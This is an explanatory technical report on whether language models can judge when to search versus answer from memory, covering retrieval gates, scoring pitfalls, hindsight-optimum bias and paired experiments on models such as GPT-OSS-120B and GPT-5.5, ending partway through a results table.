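# Can language models decide when to look things up? The reliability of self-triggered retrieval and its effect on factual accuracy

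## Background: answering from memory or looking it up

A large language model is a program that generates text using billions of numerical weights, which its developers fit to a very large body of writing. The weights store much of the factual information in that writing, so a model can answer many factual questions without consulting a source. Most assistants built on these models can also search the web or a store of documents before they answer. Increasingly, the model itself decides for each question whether to answer from what it learned in training or look the answer up first.

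*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) illustrates the choice with two questions a user might ask in a row: which treaty governs international sales of conventional weapons, and which precious metal lost 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November 2025. Any capable model can answer the first (the Arms Trade Treaty) from training. The answer to the second comes from a single day's market report, published after the tested models were trained. Searching for the first answer would take time and money without improving it, but without a search the models could only guess at the second.

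### What a model can recall

Parametric memory is what a model can recall from its trained weights (also called parameters) without an outside source. It is known to be less reliable for recent facts and rare ones.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes models as frozen snapshots of world knowledge, because their weights can't contain anything written after the developers fixed the training text. The date at which that text ends is called the training cutoff. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the example of asking a model how old an actor is today. If the actor died after the cutoff, the Wikipedia article in the training text is out of date, and the model's answer will be too.

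Searching whenever a question concerns something after the model's training cutoff is a hard rule to apply, because the cutoff is difficult to determine. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because different stages of training used text from different periods. Models' own statements about their cutoffs are also unreliable. Some state a cutoff that is too early and also make up events from long after their real one.

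A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it, especially if the fact is rare. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test separately whether a model has stored a fact, meaning that it can reproduce the fact when given the passage leading up to it, and whether it can recall the fact when asked an ordinary question. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet they failed to recall 26–34% of them when they had to answer at once, and 11–12% even when they had time to reason first. Among the facts that Gemini-3-Pro had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of those from the most-visited Wikipedia pages and 63.3% of those from the least-visited. A user who asks once would meet fewer failures than these figures suggest, because the test required a model to answer four versions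 of each question correctly, including two that reversed the question (from "where did Oasis play their first gig?" to "who played their first gig there?"). Still, the results show that there is often no clear yes-or-no answer to whether a model knows a fact, which is a problem for any system that relies on that answer to decide whether to search.

### What retrieval adds, and how it fails

Retrieval means fetching text from outside the model, by web search or from a document store, before answering. The system usually turns the question into one or more search queries. A search engine or index returns passages that share words with the query or resemble it in meaning. The system adds the best few to the prompt with the question, and the model generates its answer from that prompt. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

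Looking something up can fail at several points. The model may search for the wrong thing, the search may miss the page that holds the answer, or the model may get the right page and still answer incorrectly. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, studied 144 questions about fast-changing facts and found that the last of these was the main cause of failure for the two best systems they tested.

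One example from Hu and colleagues concerns the record for most Album of the Year wins at the Grammys. An old page has two sound engineers, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea, tied on four wins, which was true until February 2024. A newer page names Taylor Swift, who leads only among artists. A fabricated page gives the record to John Hanes, with six. The researchers always supplied the pages with the right answer and varied what came with them. GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model, scored 70.8% with the right pages alone. Adding outdated pages lowered this to 64.6%, and adding a mixture of outdated and off-target pages lowered it to 55.6%. When the researchers added false pages and hid the web addresses, the score fell to 34.0%. The last figure shows how easily false pages can mislead a model, but it is weak evidence of how often the open web does so, because the researchers wrote or redated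 the false pages themselves.

### Where the gate sits

A retrieval gate is whatever determines whether a system retrieves information for a question or for a step in a longer task. A system can instead retrieve every time. Van Duijn and colleagues note that this keeps the engineering simple but can hurt efficiency and accuracy. Systems with a gate put it in one of three places.

**A separate classifier**, usually a much smaller model than the one that answers, reads the question first and chooses how it should be answered. In Adaptive-RAG (Jeong et al., 2024), the classifier predicts how complex the question is and picks a retrieval strategy to match. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, object that such a classifier acts too early to take account of the search results and ignores the answering model's own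 knowledge.

**A threshold on an uncertainty score.** The system scores how uncertain the model is, for instance by measuring how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words, and retrieves when the score rises above a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, which determines how often the system searches.

**The model can request a search itself** in the middle of its output. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the model's context, and the model continues writing. Self-RAG, a 2023 system, uses a model trained to write a special marker for this purpose. Current assistants mostly use a general-purpose tool call, and their instructions can affect when they search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan, for example, prompted models to search only for current information or for obscure facts they did not know.

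Retrieval is self-triggered when the model itself decides to look something up, or when a signal read from the model triggers the lookup. This includes search calls the model makes and retrieval that starts when the model's uncertainty crosses a threshold. It doesn't include retrieval triggered by a classifier that sees only the wording of the question.

### Right and wrong decisions

The benefit of retrieval on a question is the resulting change in answer quality, which can be negative. Some papers call this benefit utility. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether retrieval would help and whether the system retrieved. The examples assume a capable model.

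| | Retrieval would improve the answer | Retrieval would not improve the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The system retrieves** | Correct search: "Which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November 2025?" | Over-retrieval: "How many eggs do tigers lay?" |
| **The system answers from memory** | Under-retrieval: "How old is this actor today?", when the actor died last month | Correct restraint: "Which agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms?" |

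Over-retrieval is retrieving when it does not improve the answer, and under-retrieval is answering from memory when retrieval would have improved the answer. Over-retrieval often leaves the answer unchanged and wastes only time and money, but it sometimes reduces accuracy by turning a good answer into a bad one.

Many papers instead use the terms "over-search" and "under-search", though not always with the same meaning. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), the source of the tiger question, uses "over-searching" for searches that cannot improve the response, including searches on questions that have no answer. *SAAS* (2026) applies the word both to whole questions that the model could have answered from memory and to individual searches that the model runs after it already has enough evidence.

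*Search Wisely* (2025) assesses each step of a longer task. It counts a search as an over-search if the model could have reached the same intermediate answer from its own knowledge and the earlier steps. It counts a step without a search as an under-search if the answer is wrong, even if a search would not have corrected it. The resulting under-search rate is always at least as high as the under-retrieval rate as defined in this report, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

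### Need and benefit

The *Search Wisely* definition of under-search runs together two things that are worth keeping apart. A model has a need on a question when it cannot answer well enough from memory. Whether search would meet that need is a further matter. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, make the distinction precise by running each model twice on every question, once without the tool and once with its use required. If the two answers score $s_{\text{memory}}$ and $s_{\text{search}}$ on a scale from 0 to 1, there is a need when $s_{\text{memory}}$ falls below some acceptable level, and the benefit is

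$$\Delta = s_{\text{search}} - s_{\text{memory}}.$$

The maximum score is 1, so the benefit of a search is at most $1 - s_{\text{memory}}$. If a model already answers perfectly from memory, searching can only leave its score unchanged or lower it.

Search often fails to help a model that needs it. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to describe 500 people, places and other entities taken from real chat logs, and sorted the factual accuracy of each answer into a low, middle or high band. The model's unaided answer fell short of the high band on 350 entities, and search lifted it into a higher band on only 44% of those. On the other 150, where the unaided answer was already in the high band, search pushed it into a lower one 32% of the time. The 44% figure probably understates the benefit of search somewhat, because the middle band runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and an answer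 can improve considerably without leaving it.

Search may not help a model even when it needs help. The relevant page may not exist, the search may miss it, or other pages may mislead the model, as in the Grammy example. For some questions, no page could help. Xie and colleagues include "Who will be the president of the United States in 2075?", which nobody can answer, and "What is the capital of Georgia?", which requires asking whether the user means the country or the US state.

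Whether a model needs to look something up also depends as much on the model as on the question. On the same 500 entities, the small model Llama3.2-3B scored 0.58 from memory and 0.70 when it always searched. The much stronger GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 from memory and 0.86 with search. Calderon and colleagues found the cause of such differences in the Gemma 3 family, where the smallest model, with 1 billion weights, had failed to store 85% of the facts tested and the 27-billion-weight model had failed to store 23%. A model's training cutoff matters as well. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares six small open models on 3,511 samples each, and the one with the earliest cutoff, September 2022, gave the most outdated answers and the most invented ones.

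But models that need search more do not always benefit more from it. On Hu and colleagues' questions with fast-changing answers, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 11.8% right from memory and 16.0% with search. GPT-5.4 went from 48.6% to 70.1%. The weaker model presumably gained less because making sense of conflicting pages also takes ability.

It is therefore risky to give a question a fixed "needs search" label. The label is safest in extreme cases, such as questions about news from after every tested model's cutoff. For other questions, the only way to know whether a particular model needs search is to run it with and without search.

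### Abstention and scoring

Besides answering from memory or searching, a model can abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer or saying that the question cannot be answered. *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts "I don't know", "I am not sure", and replies that point out what is wrong with the question as abstentions. It does not count a reply that answers the question as written without a caveat. Because models can abstain, Xie and colleagues report two accuracies: the share of correct answers on answerable questions and the share of abstentions on unanswerable ones.

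Other tests give no credit for abstaining. Pathirage and Srijomkwan offer "Not enough information to answer" as a fifth choice on every question, but count it as incorrect when calculating accuracy. When a search tool is available, they also treat abstaining on a news question without searching as a failure to act on a gap in knowledge. By the definitions above, this is under-retrieval if a search would have found the answer. Wu and colleagues score a refusal on their open-ended questions as zero, the same as an answer in which every claim is false.

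For questions with a short correct answer, researchers mostly score in one of these ways:

- **Exact match** gives credit only if the model's answer is identical to the reference answer, usually after software has removed differences such as capital letters.
- **Answer containment** gives credit if the reference answer appears anywhere in the model's answer. Some papers, including that of Dado and colleagues, call this exact match too.
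- **F1** gives partial credit for the words that the two answers share.
- **A model as judge** means that a second language model reads the question, the reference and the answer, and rules on whether the answer is correct.

Exact match penalizes models for answering in sentences or even adding a symbol, so "93.5%" is marked wrong if the reference is "93.5". *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared scoring methods with human verdicts on 1,288 answers. The correlation with human verdicts was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best of three judge models. Containment is more lenient and sometimes accepts wrong answers. In an example from *Not One Belief* (2026), the correct answer is Edward Hopper, and a model that answers "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" is marked correct because its answer includes Hopper's name.

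Judges also make mistakes. The judge that Xie and colleagues used agreed with human annotators 84% of the time. *Not One Belief* kept containment as its main score after its judge missed the accuracy standard the researchers had set in advance. For long answers, which have no single reference to match, Wu and colleagues had one model split the text into separate claims and another check each claim on the web. The score was the share of claims that passed this check.

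The scoring method matters more here than in most question answering, because the benefit of retrieval is the difference between two scores, one with retrieval and one without. If a model answers more tersely when it has a page to copy from, its exact-match score can rise even though the facts are the same. Graded scores have a similar problem. Dado and colleagues found that retrieval had a negative effect on more than 30% of questions from HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining several facts. But they scored each answer on a continuous scale by how closely its meaning matched the reference, so some of those losses may only reflect slightly worse wording of the same answer.

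## How much accuracy a wrong retrieval decision can cost

A wrong retrieval decision lowers accuracy only if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. On many questions the model gets the same result with or without search, so the decision doesn't affect the score. Counting the questions that search would fix and those it would spoil is enough to work out how much accuracy wrong decisions lose.

### Four groups of questions

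Suppose someone has a model answer 1,000 questions twice, once from memory and once with search, and marks each answer right or wrong. Each question then falls into one of four groups. The numbers here are invented.

| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| **Right from memory** | 550 (right both ways) | 60 (memory-only) |
| **Wrong from memory** | 250 (search-only) | 140 (wrong both ways) |

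A system that never searches scores 550 + 60 = 610, and one that always searches scores 550 + 250 = 800. The hindsight optimum, the score of a gate that always picks the better of the two outcomes, is 550 + 60 + 250 = 860.

The gate's choice can't affect the 550 questions that the model gets right both ways or the 140 that it gets wrong both ways. Only the memory-only and search-only groups matter for accuracy. Compared with always searching, a gate gains a right answer for each memory-only question on which it skips the search, and loses one for each search-only question on which it does so. Let $M$ and $S$ be the shares of all questions in these two groups, and let $m$ and $s$ be the fractions of each group on which the gate skips the search. Then

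$$\text{gain over always searching} = M m - S s.$$

A gate that skips search for half of the memory-only group and a fifth of the search-only group gains 30 correct answers and loses 50. It scores 780, which is 20 fewer than always searching, even though it partly distinguishes the two groups. To break even, it would have to skip memory-only questions at $S/M = 250/60$, or about 4.2, times the rate at which it skips search-only ones, but its ratio is only 2.5.

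The same signal might still be useful with a stricter threshold. If the gate skipped the search only when the model was very sure, it might skip 20% of the memory-only group and 2% of the search-only group, gaining 12 answers and losing 5, for a net gain of 7. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* gives the general form of this comparison. On a graph of $m$ against $s$, all gates with the same accuracy lie on a straight line, whose slope here is the break-even ratio.

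Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) prove in *Know Before You Fetch* that a gate can beat the better of the two fixed policies by at most the smaller of $M$ and $S$, which is 60 questions in the example. They also measured both shares for two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on about 2,000 questions from each of three standard question sets. In some runs, each question came with its own small pool of passages, which usually contained the answer. In others, the system searched 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The model read the top five passages.

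| Questions, model and source | Search-only | Memory-only | Most a gate can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pool | 33.7% | 3.7% | 3.7 points |
| Natural Questions, 8B, pool | 44.3% | 2.1% | 2.1 points |
| MS MARCO, 8B, pool | 18.9% | 2.8% | 2.8 points |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | 14.7% | 13.2% | 13.2 points |
| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | 16.9% | 8.4% | 8.4 points |
| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | 9.2% | 15.8% | 9.2 points |
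| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | 12.3% | 12.5% | 12.3 points |

When retrieval is good, always searching is hard to improve on. On Natural Questions with pools, a perfect gate, which would always choose correctly between searching and answering from memory, would add only 2.1 points. To break even, a gate would have to skip search on questions the model gets right only from memory at 21 times the rate it does on questions the model gets right only with search. Gating can improve accuracy more when retrieval often misleads the model.

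### What changes when models know more

A model that knows more facts can answer more questions from memory, so questions move out of the search-only group. The memory-only group may also grow, because the model has more right answers that a bad page could turn wrong. Both changes occurred in the Wikipedia runs when Dong and colleagues replaced the 8B model with the 32B one. On TriviaQA, always searching went from slightly better than never searching to clearly worse.

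Suppose a stronger model gets 770 of the 1,000 questions right with or without search, 80 right only from memory, 90 right only with search and 60 wrong either way. These numbers are also invented, but their totals are like those of GPT-5.5 in the entity test by Wu and colleagues, where the hindsight optimum was 0.94. Never searching scores 850, always searching scores 860, and the hindsight optimum is 940. The break-even ratio is 90/80, or about 1.1. The gate that skips search for half of the memory-only group and a fifth of the search-only group gains 40 answers and loses 18, so it scores 882. That is 22 more than always searching, whereas the same gate lost 20 answers with the weaker model.

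Better search would have the opposite effect, by shrinking the memory-only group. The balance also depends on scoring. Qwen3-32B gave longer answers when it had passages to read, and long answers are more likely to be marked correct under answer containment. On Natural Questions with Wikipedia, a gate limited to an average of two passages per question beat the best policy without a gate by 3.5 points under containment, but by only 0.6 under exact match.

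### When searches cost something

So far a search has been free. Let $c$ be the cost of one search measured in right answers, so that $c = 0.05$ means that 20 searches are worth as much as one right answer. If the model's chance of being right on question $x$ is $p_{\text{memory}}(x)$ without search and $p_{\text{search}}(x)$ with it, the system should search when

$$p_{\text{search}}(x) - p_{\text{memory}}(x) > c.$$

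This is the threshold rule: search only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

Many gates estimate only the model's chance of being right from memory, but search accuracy also varies from question to question. If search were 80% accurate on every question and worth doing only when it raised accuracy by more than 5 percentage points, that estimate would be enough, and the system should search whenever it was below 75%. According to *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025), a threshold on uncertainty works only if, on average, retrieval doesn't help on questions below the threshold and doesn't hurt on those above it. Obscure facts could violate this condition because the model is unsure of them, but there may also be few good pages about them.

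Once searches have a cost, the two outer groups matter too, because skipping a search there saves money without changing the answer. Go back to the first example, and suppose the gate skips half of all the questions that the model can answer from memory and a fifth of those it can't. It then skips 383 searches in total:

- 275 on questions that the model gets right both ways
- 30 on memory-only questions
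- 50 on search-only questions
- 28 on questions that the model gets wrong both ways

Using the gate avoids 383 searches but loses 20 right answers. This is worthwhile if avoiding one search is worth more than 20/383, or about 0.05, of a right answer. If it is worth more than about 0.28 of a right answer, never searching is better still.

The gate may also take time, because the system often has to generate a trial answer from memory to measure its uncertainty. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with pools, Dong and colleagues estimate that this takes 107 milliseconds, while retrieving and reading one passage takes 146. The gate therefore saves time only if it skips more than 73% of searches. Across their seven settings, this break-even share was 73–96% when the system would otherwise read one passage and 39–67% when it would read five. Those figures come from a fast local index that returned a passage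 in 18 milliseconds. Web search is usually slower, which would lower the break-even share. A model that requests searches itself doesn't need a separate trial answer.

### When searches are limited

If the system is limited to 617 searches per 1,000 questions, the number the gate in the example uses, it can no longer search on every question. The simplest alternative to the gate is then to search on 617 questions chosen at random, which yields 610 + 0.617 × 190, or about 727 correct answers. The gate still yields 780, about 53 more.

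In general, a gate beats random searching at the same rate if the questions on which it searches benefit more than the average question. Dong and colleagues write the difference as a covariance:

$$\text{gate} - \text{random} = \mathrm{Cov}(g, \Delta),$$

where $g$ is 1 when the gate searches and 0 when it doesn't, and $\Delta$ is the benefit of search on that question. This is a much lower bar than beating a system that always searches, so a paper that compares its gate only with random searching may make it look more useful than it is.

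Their experiments fit this account. When retrieval was limited to an average of half a passage per question, a gate based on the model's confidence beat the best policy without a gate in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. When the limit was one passage or more, the gate had a substantial advantage only in some of the Wikipedia settings, where retrieval made many correct answers wrong.

A model with a budget of $K$ searches would ideally use them on the $K$ questions where searching helps most, which requires ranking the questions. A model that decides on each question separately may use up its budget on early questions where searching helps little. To measure this, Wu and colleagues counted only the first $K$ searches that each model chose to make.

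### Why the hindsight optimum is too high

Researchers often judge a gate by how close it comes to the hindsight optimum. Wu and colleagues call theirs an upper bound because it uses the outcomes both with and without retrieval, which no real system has in advance. The bound is loose because it also includes lucky answers that no gate could have predicted.

Suppose that on every question a model has an 85% chance of being right from memory and, independently, an 85% chance of being right with search. Neither choice is ever better than the other, so every gate scores 85% on average. But if researchers run the model once each way, at least one of the two answers will be right on

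$$1 - 0.15 \times 0.15 = 97.75\%$$

of questions. The memory-only and search-only groups will each contain 12.75% of questions. That looks like an excellent case for gating, with a break-even ratio of 1 and almost 13 points to gain, but no gate could gain any of them.

Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, separates the two quantities. The best that a gate can achieve on a question is the larger of the two probabilities, $\max(p_{\text{memory}}, p_{\text{search}})$. If the attempts are independent, the hindsight optimum instead averages

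$$1 - (1 - p_{\text{memory}})(1 - p_{\text{search}}).$$

The difference is the chance that the better option fails while the other succeeds. It is zero when the better option always succeeds or the other never does. If the attempts are not independent, the hindsight optimum can be anywhere from the larger of the two success probabilities to their sum, capped at 1.

Chen measured the difference for a related problem, choosing which of 11 small open models should answer a question. With 30 answers per model to each question, the hindsight optimum was too high by 0.4 points on school mathematics, 3.5 on harder mathematics and 5.1 on graduate-level science. Chen's follow-up, *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), reported a figure far below 3.5 for the harder mathematics with current reasoning models, but it also changed the number of models and the test procedure. These figures don't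 carry over directly to retrieval, where there are only two options but the search results can also vary.

Part of GPT-5.5's apparent room for improvement in the entity test, from 0.86 with constant search to 0.94, is probably due to luck. The model ran only once with each option, at a setting that makes its output vary. A single run can't separate luck from a real difference, because it gives an estimated probability of either 0 or 1.

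Repeated runs help, but picking the option with the better average still favours options that scored well by chance. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times on each question in 16 tests. This effect inflated the estimated best accuracy by 1.2% on average and by up to 8.7%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports a similar problem in choosing how many answers to sample before taking a majority vote. The apparent gain from a perfect choice was 14 to 17 points, but probably only 10 to 14 were reachable.

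Even the corrected ceiling assumes that both probabilities are available to the gate for every question. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 methods for choosing between models and finds that many reach about the same accuracy, far below what the best choices in hindsight would achieve. The paper suggests that the question alone gives too little information to choose well, and that evidence from a first attempt might help. Retrieval gates can use such evidence, since the model can draft an answer before deciding whether to retrieve. The confidence gates that Dong and colleagues tested used a draft in this way, but with a budget of two passages per question they achieved at most 30% of the possible gain over the best policy without a gate, though some of that possible gain was presumably also due to luck.

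### When a wrong answer is worse than no answer

Plain accuracy treats a wrong answer and an abstention alike. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a scoring rule that penalises guessing: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and minus $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above $t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. (The preprint prints 2, but its own formula gives 3, the value that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses.)

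If the model never abstains, the penalty doesn't change which gate is best. In the first example, always searching scores 800 − 3 × 200 = 200 points and the gate scores 780 − 3 × 220 = 120. The gap is 80 points, up from 20 without the penalty, because each right answer that turns wrong now lowers the score by 4 points instead of 1. This makes it harder to justify saving searches by giving up right answers.

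In this example, abstaining well improves the score more than deciding perfectly when to search. A perfect gate that never abstains scores 860 − 3 × 140 = 440. A system that always searches, but abstains on half of its 200 wrong answers and none of its right ones, scores 800 − 3 × 100 = 500.

The value of a search also changes. With a penalty of 3, a model that has probability $p$ of being right, and abstains when it should, expects a score of

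$$v(p) = \max(0,\; 4p - 3).$$

Suppose a search raises the chance of a right answer from 70% to 95%. The search adds 0.25 points under plain accuracy and 0.80 under the penalty, because the model can now answer instead of abstaining. A search that raises the chance from 40% to 70% seems to add nothing under the penalty, since the model should abstain either way.

But 70% may be an average over very different results. For example, the search might find a clear answer 60% of the time, leaving the model 95% likely to be right, and leave it only 32.5% likely to be right the rest of the time. If the model can tell these cases apart, it can answer when the search finds a clear answer and abstain otherwise, which makes the search worth 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48 points. A gate for a system that can abstain therefore has to account for how clearly the search will settle the question, as well as how much it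 will raise average accuracy.

### A statistical model of the choice

The sums above take the probabilities as given. Biau and Boyer (2026), in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, model where they come from. In their simplified version of retrieval, a question is a point $x$ in a space where similar questions lie close together, and there is a fixed list of possible answers. The language model gives each answer $y$ a probability $p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$. The retriever finds the $k$ stored examples nearest to $x$, and $\hat r(y \mid x)$ is the share of them that have answer $y$. The system mixes the two:

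$$p(y \mid x) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x) + \lambda\,\hat r(y \mid x).$$

The weight $\lambda$ can vary by question. When $\lambda$ is 0, the system relies entirely on the model's memory, and when it is 1, entirely on the retrieved examples.

The framework also measures how closely the retrieved examples match the question. If $d_j$ is the distance from the question to its $j$-th nearest example, the trust weight is

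$$w(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-d_j^2}.$$

It is close to 1 when the examples are close to the question and falls towards 0 as they get further away. For a gate that must choose one source or the other, Biau and Boyer show that the best rule is to use retrieval when

$$\ell_{\text{LM}}(x) - \ell_r(x) > \zeta\,(1 - w(x)).$$

Here $\ell_{\text{LM}}$ and $\ell_r$ are the expected errors of the model and the retriever, measured by log loss, which heavily penalises giving a low probability to the right answer. The constant $\zeta$ sets how strongly the rule discourages retrieval when the examples are far away. This is the threshold rule again, weighing an improvement in log loss against a penalty for poor matches. Because the rule compares expected errors, lucky answers don't count in the gate's favour. But computing those errors exactly requires the true probability of each answer, which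 a real system doesn't have.

The main analysis assumes that the language model stays fixed and that the stored examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as users' questions. The results about large stores also assume that the probability of each answer being right changes smoothly between similar questions. Under these assumptions, the retrieved shares approach the true probabilities as the store grows, if $k$ also grows but more slowly. The gate then eventually uses retrieval wherever the model's own probabilities are wrong.

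The web fits these assumptions poorly, because many pages are outdated, copied from one another or false. Biau and Boyer also consider stores that don't match the questions. The trust weight falls when a question is far from everything in the store, which shifts the gate back towards memory. But the weight doesn't fall when a nearby example has the wrong answer, so an outdated page about exactly the right Grammy record would get full trust.

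Their test on real data used images of handwritten digits, with a simple classifier standing in for the language model. The classifier, trained with 30% of its labels replaced at random, scored 93.3% alone. Retrieving the nearest examples scored 94.4%, and the gated system scored 95.4%, or about five more correct answers than retrieval alone on the 540 test images. Adding noise to the images lowered all three scores but widened the gated system's lead. At one noise level it scored 44%, against 39% for retrieval and 32% for the classifier. The experiment shows that the rule can work when both sources are unreliable in different ways, but it didn't use a language model or text.

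## Experiments that compare the model's choice with both alternatives

To judge a model's decision whether to search, researchers need to know how it would have done with the other choice. In a paired experiment, they run the model on the same questions without search and with forced search. The fullest version adds a run in which the model chooses whether to search, which shows how often it picks the better option.

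A count of searches can't show whether a model searches when it needs to. *AdaSearch* (2025), a paper on training models to decide when to search, points out that such a count mixes necessary searches with unnecessary ones. A model that searches on 30% of questions may have chosen the questions where searching helps most, or questions where it makes no difference.

The design also allows a comparison with random searching, the baseline from the previous section. If a model searches on a share $r$ of the questions, searching at random equally often would score, on average,

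$$s_{\text{never}} + r\,(s_{\text{always}} - s_{\text{never}}).$$

A model that only matches this baseline has shown no skill in choosing when to search.

### Popularity as a gate

Before models routinely decided when to look things up, researchers compared their answers to each question with and without retrieval. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions. They took 16 kinds of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into questions using fixed templates, such as "Who was the director of …?" They measured the popularity of each question's subject by its Wikipedia page views.

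The strongest of the ten models tested, a version of GPT-3, correctly answered 35% of the questions from memory, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On those 4,000 questions, a model with 6 billion weights scored 15% and one with 20 billion scored 16%.

The researchers then gave GPT-3 the single best paragraph that a retriever called Contriever could find on Wikipedia. The questions fell into the four groups described in the previous section:

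| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| **Right from memory** | 24% | 10% |
| **Wrong from memory** | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval therefore changed 10% of the answers from right to wrong and 17% from wrong to right. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer for only 14% of the questions where retrieval introduced an error, compared with 88% of those where it corrected one and 42% of all questions.

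Since GPT-3 tended to know popular subjects already, Mallen and colleagues used popularity as the gate. Their system retrieved only when the subject's page views fell below a threshold, tuned separately for each kind of fact. The best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than any system without a gate. In that version the model wrote a background passage before answering from memory, so the gate and the four groups above don't fully explain the gain. Gating also halved the cost of using GPT-3. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights gained much less because, with their tuned thresholds, they retrieved almost every time.

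This gate isn't self-triggered, because it depends on the subject of the question rather than a signal from the model. It also relies on each question having one clear subject and a known type of fact. Questions built from templates always have both, but real users' questions may not. The 10% figure comes from a 2022 model that read one paragraph per question, so the figure may be quite different for current systems.

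### Seven models that choose for themselves

Wu and colleagues ran the full design, including the run with a free choice, on six open models with 3 to 120 billion weights and on the April 2026 version of GPT-5.5. They used three web-search tasks:

- **Entity** is the set of 500 names from real ChatGPT logs that the first section described. The names include "National Guards" and "CDA01", a product code for an electrical part, and 238 of them have no Wikipedia page.
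- **InVivoQuery** consists of 500 questions that users asked in the same logs, such as "how does walmart 401k match work". Half of them had triggered a web search in the original conversation.
- **BFCL** consists of 314 short factual questions, such as "What is the birthplace of Usher?" The researchers got them by splitting up 100 multi-step questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use.

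The search tool returned up to five Google results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address. The models couldn't open the pages. Answers on Entity and InVivoQuery received the claim-by-claim score from the first section, with GPT-4o as the judge. On BFCL, a judge model marked each answer right or wrong against a reference.

On the Entity task, all seven models scored at least as well when they always searched as when they chose whether to search. The values in the random-searching column come from applying the formula above to the published scores.

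| Model | Never search | Always search | Own choice (search rate) | Random at that rate | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.78 | 0.85 |
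| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Qwen3-30B-IT, Gemma and Llama matched always searching because they searched almost every time. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B searched selectively, beating random searching by about 6 and 4 points, respectively. GPT-OSS-120B got nearly three quarters of the gain from constant search with 30% of the searches.

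GPT-5.5 skipped two thirds of the searches and scored about one point lower than it did when always searching. Skipping at random would have done equally well, because searching hardly changed its average score. Searching helped a lot on some questions and hurt a lot on others, so picking the better option for each question in hindsight would have scored 0.94.

Mistral never searched on the Entity task, so it stayed at 0.70 when it could have scored 0.83. It was able to use the tool, since it searched on 44% of the InVivoQuery questions and 80% of the BFCL questions. The wording of the Entity prompts may explain the difference. Each had the form "In a paragraph, could you tell me what you know about CDA01?", which could reasonably be read as a request to answer from memory.

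When GPT-OSS-120B was forced to search, 154 of its 500 answers moved into a higher band of factual accuracy, 56 moved into a lower one and 290 stayed in the same band. In hindsight, the best choice was to search for 61% of the entities, about twice as many as the model chose. The model's missed searches must therefore have exceeded its wasted ones by 31 percentage points.

### Where forced search did harm

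Always searching did less well on the two other tasks.

| Model | InVivoQuery: never | Always | Own choice | BFCL: never | Always | Own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
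| Gemma3-27B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

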